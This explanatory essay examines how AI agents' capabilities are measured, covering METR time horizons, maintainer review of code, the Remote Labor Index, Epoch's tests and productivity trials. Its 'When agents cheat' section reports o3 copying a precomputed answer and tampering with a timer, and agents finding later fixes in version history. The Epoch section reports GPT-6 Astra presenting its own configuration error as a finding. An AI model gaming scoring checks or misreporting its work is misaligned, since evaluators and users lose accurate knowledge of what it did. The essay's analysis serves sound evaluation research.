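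A deeper objection is that the time a task takes humans may be a poor measure of how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results for 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty directly, based on which models passed it and how often. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a true horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models in the two-to-30-minute range, the corrected horizons fell outside METR's original margins of error.

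This finding does little to undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's formula assumed a steady relation between time and difficulty, so it ignored the flat stretch. Its chart therefore shows ability quite accurately even where the times in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relation between time and difficulty could turn unusually flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the suite.

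Progress that looks exponential when measured in hours looks steady on their ability scale, because each equal step in ability multiplies the time horizon by about the same amount. People who call the progress steady and people who call it exponential may therefore be describing the same results.

People also fail long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the agents' success rates with those of the people METR paid. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable than the people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. The comparison with people is fair, but the fast doubling comes partly from the definition. The horizon is the point where the two success curves cross, and when two sloping curves lie close together, a small upward shift in one can move that point a long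 way.

### When agents cheat

A scoring program checks an agent's result but usually not how the agent got it. In June 2025, METR described a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program faster. The model found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. It cheated in about 30% of its runs on one small set of research tasks, but fewer than 1% on a much larger set. Later that year, users of SWE-bench noticed that some agents had searched a project's version history and found the later fix for the problem they were supposed to solve. The benchmark's maintainers closed that loophole.

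METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the runs that are flagged. METR must then decide how to count the runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, passes four honestly, cheats in two and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR drops those runs, and 75% if they count as passes. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds of success. If that happened at every task length, the horizon in the worked example above would rise from one hour to three.

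This became a practical problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, which cheated so much that its score depended on how METR counted the cheating. None of the three rules is quite right. An agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Dropping the run probably overstates its ability, because agents have more reason to cheat where they are stuck. For anyone using the agent, counting the run as a failure makes the most sense, since the agent did not do the work but presented it as finished.

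Cheating by one model affects one point on the chart. Cheating would distort the trend if newer models did it more often than older ones and the reviewers missed some of it.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its replacement for the saturated chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite.

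*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

Six months earlier, the old suite was saturated and could not have shown whether progress was continuing or slowing down. The new tasks rule out a slowdown that the old suite would have missed, at least for work that a program can check. They are weaker evidence of how capable agents are in absolute terms. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, a weakness that once affected mainly the longest tasks. The "working week" figure therefore depends on somebody's judgement of how long such a task would take.

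Results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own staff's work, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America does not explain how a design could clear the bar and still not be useful. The most likely explanation is that METR set the bar below the standard of its own published work.

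The gap fits the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is easy when a program can check for success but hard when judging it takes an expert's opinion or months of waiting. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of progress that were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up in the same way.

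OpenAI reported a similar gap that week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, and the investor Ramez Naam used company data to put the difference at more than thirtyfold. METR had never claimed otherwise, and it warns in its explanation of the chart that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test. When METR earlier compared different fields, it found very different levels of performance but similar exponential trends in most of them, which is a reason to expect improvement elsewhere too.

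No one yet knows how fast agents' judgement is improving. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to stay hard to establish. There are few such tasks, each needs skilled people to grade it, and the grades are not in units that can double. A move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in one year may be as large as the gains in programming, or much smaller. The chart can give a doubling time only for work that a program can mark, so the most precise figures on the speed of progress cover the kind of work at which agents are improving most.

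## Tests that hold agents to the standard of paid work

The maintainers of a shared project may reject code that passes its tests because it ignores the project's conventions, duplicates existing code, or breaks a feature that no test covers. A client can likewise turn down a floor plan that meets every written requirement. Several research groups have therefore asked people who know a trade whether they would accept an agent's work. Acceptance rates are far below scores on automatically graded benchmarks, but both are rising.

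### Code that passed the tests

For a study of this kind published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR asked them to accept it or request revisions much as they would in their normal work.

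Maintainers' decisions vary, so a rejection does not always mean that the code was bad. To measure this variation, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Before adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency, the acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the automatic score. After the adjustment, the gap was 24 points, and about half of the changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

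The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good code from a model as often as good code from a person. It also depends on a sample of only 47 human-written changes, so the true acceptance rate for such code could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old human changes, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

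For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the change failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was just of poor quality. These reasons show some progress that the acceptance rate does not. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it passed the tests on many issues where the older model had failed them, and fell short there only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's further gains were mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code by this standard than Anthropic's models.

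METR did not conclude that agents were unable to write acceptable code. Human programmers normally revise their work after a review, but each agent submitted only one attempt. METR thought better instructions could probably resolve many of the complaints about quality. But the study was generous to the agents in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a change included proper tests.

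The study provides only weak evidence about the pace of progress. Adjusted acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only the models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Adjusted acceptance may therefore be rising more slowly than the automatic score or at the same rate.

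All five models are now old. FrontierCode, a more recent test from Cognition, the developer of Devin, sets difficult programming tasks whose solutions must meet the standards of production code. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for the test's hardest part. GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 29.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's, but they suggest that agents kept getting better at writing code to a professional standard.

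### Freelance projects

Most freelance work on a computer is not programming. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, 3D modelling, graphic design, video and audio. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41.

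The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

An evaluator reads the brief, opens both sets of files and compares the agent's work with the professional's on a three-point scale:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
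2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliable ratings when nearly all the work fails, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree 94% of the time.

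The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
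| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the sample sizes, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 5% for the first agent and between about 12% and 21% for Fable 5.

Before the last three results, the top score had risen by only four projects, so it was fair to say that the index had barely moved. In June 2026, a week after Fable 5's release, Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, was still telling human-resources managers that agents rarely met professional standards on a Scale AI benchmark. At an automation rate of 15.8%, evaluators still rejected about five projects in six, but the rate had risen more than sixfold in about eight months, doubling roughly every three months.

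Progress can be fast while the rate is still low, but the fast growth so far does not show that agents are close to replacing freelancers. Two more doublings would bring the rate to 63% and a third would take it past 100%, so growth has to slow before long, though five results are too few to tell at what level.

The rejected work had also improved. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those made by earlier AI models and looked convincing at first, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged the ring unprofessional.

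### How much came from the scaffold

The newer models also had a better scaffold. Opus 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. For the last three results in the table, the Center for AI Safety used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, and added a tool that let the agent see the screen, click and type. Each agent could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A separate "critic" agent inspected the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

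The center has not published figures that separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the models. The number of accepted projects doubled from 10 with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8, and any part of that gain could have come from the new scaffold. The number then rose to 38 with Fable 5, which ran in the same scaffold as Opus 4.8, so most of the second gain probably came from the model. Fable 5 also had a larger budget, though, at $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more. Running Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold would show how much the scaffold contributed.

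A client who only wants finished work has no reason to care which part of an agent improved. It matters more for a forecast, because developers may be able to gain only once from replacing a poor scaffold with a good one.

The budgets also capped the cost of each success. If every run had used its whole budget, Opus 4.8 would have cost $600 per accepted project and Fable 5 about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The real costs were lower, since the center set the budgets so that few runs would reach them. But these figures leave out the time a client would spend identifying the 38 of 240 deliverables worth keeping.

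Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings, "autoflation", that avoids this problem by assuming it away:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the professionals' costs)

The lowest cost of acceptable work is the agent's cost if its work passes and the professional's if it fails. Suppose an agent attempts two $200 projects at $50 each and succeeds at one. Autoflation is 1 − $250/$400, or 37.5%. A client who tried the agent on both would also pay $50 for the failed attempt and save only 25%. Autoflation therefore measures what a client could save by knowing in advance which projects the agent can do, and Answer.AI's month with Devin suggests that clients often don't know this.

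### Why people still do the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. The judge is itself an agent, which opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the one made by the agent being tested. The center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%, then tried it on two newer models.

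| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the improvement. It showed acceptance rising from 3% to almost 19%, when it actually rose to 8%. The error was larger for newer models, perhaps because their work looks better than it is.

In one architecture project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking image, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was a crude, misshapen block. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and examining it. The center considers this kind of computer use one of the agents' weakest skills, and the judge was similarly weak at it.

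Agents have probably become better at using computers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If computer use is holding agents back on the Remote Labor Index, the newest models should have a higher automation rate on it than Fable 5 did.

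### A twelve-hour horizon and a 4% automation rate

Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks but completed only 4.2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The two results are compatible because the index covers many kinds of work besides software and counts a project as complete only if a client would accept it.

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate a time horizon from the index, but the method did not work. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything did slightly better. They could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's horizon is therefore little help in predicting whether an agent can do a two-hour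 audio job, even if it is accurate for software.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job. The AI failed at every task, although Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. A larger test in October used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

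Epoch scored the results against a rubric listing what it expects from an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

A score of 65% can leave more than 35% of the work undone, because the models may have met the easier items, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and missed harder ones, such as turning it into a workable experiment. A single mistake can also spoil the parts that look finished. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The setting would have been easy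 to correct, but someone had to notice the error first, and the conclusions based on it were also wrong.

Fable 5.1 did badly at a design task for a different reason. Epoch gave the model many examples of its house style, but the model's graph had so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's own designer made a simple chart. In general, the agents were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

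Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. This is good evidence of progress, but removing the task also made the agents' results look worse. If the chart task had been included at full marks, the best average would have been about 68%, and one task in twelve would have met the required standard instead of none in eleven. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as it automates them, agents could take over much of its work and still fail every task left in the test.

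In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although those two led Epoch's index of general AI capability. By itself, this result doesn't show how much the models have improved since October, if at all, because work that goes from meeting 65% of the rubric to meeting 90% still fails.

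### Partial credit and full acceptance

The same improvement can look gradual under a test that gives partial credit and sudden under one that is all-or-nothing. Suppose a client has ten requirements and rejects the work if it misses any of them. If the requirements are independent and the agent is equally likely to meet each one, its chance of meeting them all is its chance of meeting one raised to the tenth power. The chance of completing every step of a long task falls in the same way.

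| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising the success rate on each requirement from 65% to 75% looks like modest progress under partial credit but more than quadruples the acceptance rate. In this model, the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% would take an increase from about 69% to 83% on each requirement. These figures are only illustrative, because real faults tend to occur together. They still show that accepted work can increase sixfold without the work becoming six times better, and that a low acceptance rate is weak evidence that acceptance will stay low.

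Which measure is more useful depends on who will finish the job. Unacceptable work is worth little to a client who wants to replace a freelancer. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements may be very useful to an employee who can repair it, unless finding the mistakes takes longer than doing the work from scratch.

A more lenient standard does not always bring maintainers' ratings of agents' work closer to the automatic scores. METR repeated its analysis, counting a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The human-written changes met this standard about 85% of the time. After METR adjusted for that, the agents' results were still roughly half their automatic scores, so narrow misses do not explain much of the gap.

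### Whose work the tests include

In the autumn of 2025, two benchmarks gave almost opposite impressions of agents' ability to do paid work. OpenAI's GDPval used tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and the best models came close to human professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues, who created that index, argue that benchmarks like GDPval show how much AI could help workers, but not whether it can complete whole projects. The Remote Labor Index also contains a lot of design, audio and video, where agents are weaker, so a different mix of projects would have given a different automation rate for the same agents.

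Researchers also disagree about which fields a benchmark should cover. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from 2026, both aim to cover a wide range of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say such benchmarks are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that for many tasks the best models are already not worth their price. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. It leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx in November despite doing badly at software engineering.

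That is a sensible way to follow the strongest models, but it can't show what share of ordinary work they could do. O*NET doesn't fully cover ordinary work either. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that a Stanford project called TaskNet interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. A benchmark based on O*NET could miss such tasks, so an agent that passed it might still be unable to do the job.

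### What the tests leave out

Epoch's test is realistic but covers only 11 tasks at one employer, and METR's maintainers came from three established Python projects. The Remote Labor Index is much broader, covering 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, but its designers had to exclude whatever they could not package and judge fairly. They left out physical work, projects that required contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. They also left out back-end programming, which deals with the parts of software that users do not see, because evaluators could not easily assess it in a web browser. Including it might have raised the automation rate, since agents are relatively good at programming, but including projects that depend on talking to a client would probably have lowered it.

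An agent in the Remote Labor Index starts with everything it needs, because the freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs and files, and reviewers checked that nothing essential was missing. On a real job, part of the work is finding out what the client wants, which may be spread across emails, earlier projects and conversations. In the Upwork demonstration, Devin never saw the client's full request.

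But real clients can send work back, and none of these tests gave the agent a person's comments on its first version and then judged the second. The critic in the Remote Labor Index only partly makes up for this, because it is another agent and may overlook the same faults. One comment from the client about the ring's prongs might have been enough to get the ring accepted, or Fable 5 might have needed so many corrections that hiring a jeweller's designer would have been quicker. METR suggested a study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including the time spent on reviews and revisions.

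## Experiments with users and records of agents in use

In 2025, METR timed people using AI tools, not agents working alone, on real work that included review and revision. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and their maintainers had strict standards.

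### The 2025 trial

Each developer listed bug fixes and features that the project needed, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. METR paid them $150 an hour. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of that spring.

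Earlier field experiments had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by splitting one change into two. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before randomising, so they could measure the effect on time directly:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned) − 1

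The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for task difficulty. Based on the developers' forecasts, slightly harder tasks had landed in the AI group by chance. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been trivial.

The slowdown contradicted the forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also asked 34 economists, who predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted 38%.

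Screen recordings showed where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five:

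- the developers' excessive optimism about AI;
- their deep familiarity with the code;
- the size and complexity of the projects;
- the unreliability of the AI's output;
- unwritten knowledge about each project that the AI lacked.

Three of these would matter much less to someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were compatible with large speedups in such cases. METR (2025) also worried that readers would take the study as proof that AI tools were useless, when it had just reported agents completing tasks that take people one to two hours. The two findings are fairly consistent, because a tool can do much of a task and still save its user no time if the user must then work out what it got wrong. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a fix right but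 left out documentation, tests or the required formatting.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, for $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
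|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first two intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%, which suggests that AI had become more helpful to this group. But both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish a speedup.

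Developers who took part in METR's study had to give up AI on a random half of their tasks. By late 2025, many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them refused to take part on those terms. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

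Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five that AI would speed up, the trial includes seven tasks that take six hours with AI, a saving of 14%. For this reason, METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low. The cut in pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long any one task took.

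METR's inference depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up. Developers in the first trial misjudged the average effect, and most kept using Cursor anyway, some because it made the work less tiring. Refusing to work without AI is therefore weaker evidence that AI speeds up work than it seems. But a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two can be badly wrong and still save a lot of time.

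People then repeated the result without its caveats. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objected to claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. METR's own wording also varied. The February update called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described "material acceleration" from recent models but added that the method had become unreliable.

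### Comparing two models instead

If people won't work without AI, an experiment can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model by training it further on new data.

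Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. METR counted only hours of active work, so doing something else while the agent ran didn't affect the measurement. METR also set the task, so participants couldn't hold back the work that AI would speed up most.

This is good evidence that a gain between two models, released four months apart, reached the people using them. But it comes from only one task, and a program's running time is very easy to check, so this is the kind of work at which agents have improved fastest. The figure also depends on how progress slows during the day. If the last few hours with Opus 4.6 brought only small improvements, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would count as a large time saving. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped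 compared with working by hand.

### What users' testimony is worth

In the 2025 trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80), although they knew the work very well and had no obvious reason to flatter the product. They could still tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

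Users who say that an agent doubled their speed, or that it wasted their time, are comparing what happened with a guess about how the work would have gone without it. The trial gives no reason to think that sceptics guess more accurately. Testimony is more useful when it describes something the user could observe, such as the spreadsheet that Devin produced for Answer.AI or the theme that turned out to do nothing.

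In a survey METR reported in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. If the workers exaggerated as much as the developers studied in 2025 did, the real range would be about 0.9 to 1.3. This is only a rough illustration, because the tools had improved since then and the workers were asked about value as well as speed. METR (2026) defined value as what the worker, the team or its leadership would find valuable. An analyst who used to make one chart an hour and now makes six is six times as fast, but the five extra charts may be worth very little.

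AI companies' staff also report large gains. A LessWrong post by wunan reproduces a thread by Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, about Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Heavy users at the company reported a median twofold gain and a mean above threefold, but Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated. Counts of output also overstate gains, though the gains may still be large. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers.

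People can also misreport what an agent contributed to their decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an agent and recommended a policy. For each of several choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. Participants followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Most remembered correctly what they had decided, so the omission was in how they explained it. Users may therefore give an agent too little credit for its part in their judgements, as well as too much for speed.

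### How companies make agents reliable

Records from production avoid some of these problems because they show how people set agents up when failures have consequences. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems and a survey of 306 people building agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main figures come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

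Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Auto-GPT's continuous mode, by contrast, took as many steps as the user would pay for. A company might well prefer shorter runs, because an agent with a 1% error rate per step gets all of ten steps right about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 steps. Checking after every ten steps also limits how much work an undetected mistake can spoil. These checks improve reliability without a better model, but they take up employees' attention.

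Many teams also restricted their agents by fixing the order of the steps in advance. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems. Interviewed teams said they started inside the company because mistakes there did less damage and colleagues could watch for them. One agent prepared insurance approval requests for clinicians, and another helped software engineers sort incidents by urgency. Even in products for customers, the agent usually assisted an expert who made the final decision.

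About three quarters of these teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and a similar share of the interviewed teams used no formal benchmark, partly because none existed for their task. Some found that a newer model broke prompts and software they had tuned to the old one, so they kept both models running. A benchmark gain reported when a model is released may therefore take months to reach customers, or never reach them.

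The ten-step figure describes what companies allowed, and a model limited to ten steps might have managed fifty. The survey reached people mostly through the researchers' professional networks and events about agents, and its headline figures leave out projects that never reached a pilot. Among respondents who had compared an agent with other software or human labour, 83% preferred the agent, but they were the people who had built it. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data end in November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 and later models.

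### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI's researchers give agents far more freedom, and the company has begun to publish how well the agents perform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on 18 November, covers tasks that staff delegated during their work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), rounded the figure up.

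An average of 46% hides large differences between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on the training of AI models, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference (running a model after training). OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company judged success. An AI agent reviewed the sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed and classified the outcome. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which can greatly affect the measured success rate. If 46 of 100 clear cases succeeded and another 50 were unclear, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% (46/150) to 64% (96/150). An AI judge may also be too lenient, as the Center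 for AI Safety found when it tried to automate its ratings of freelance work.

The amount of help an agent received also matters. In the six months before the September report, more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The longer the task, the more likely it is that a success credited to an agent was joint work with a researcher.

Researchers presumably delegate work that they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of their work. But OpenAI warned that staff had handed over harder and longer jobs as they came to trust the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate how much the agents had improved, unless the researchers also became better at picking suitable tasks.

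At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but so had available computing power, and OpenAI acknowledged that the two were hard to separate.

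News reports made the September findings sound stronger than they were. Fortune (2026) wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed technical help, but OpenAI had written that attendance was falling at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them. Fortune also wrote that the four-to-eight-hour tasks took agents that long, when the hours were an estimate of how long the tasks would take a person. People misread METR's time horizons in the same way.

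### Do the benchmarks exaggerate thirtyfold?

Google has published similar records for Gemini 4 Argon, a 2026 model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares both companies' data with forecasts based on benchmarks and concludes that agents are far less capable at real work than the best-known charts imply. The comparison uses 80% time horizons, which Naam's ratios imply were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

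| Source of the longer horizon | Times OpenAI's | Times Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, for the same model | 33 | 41 |
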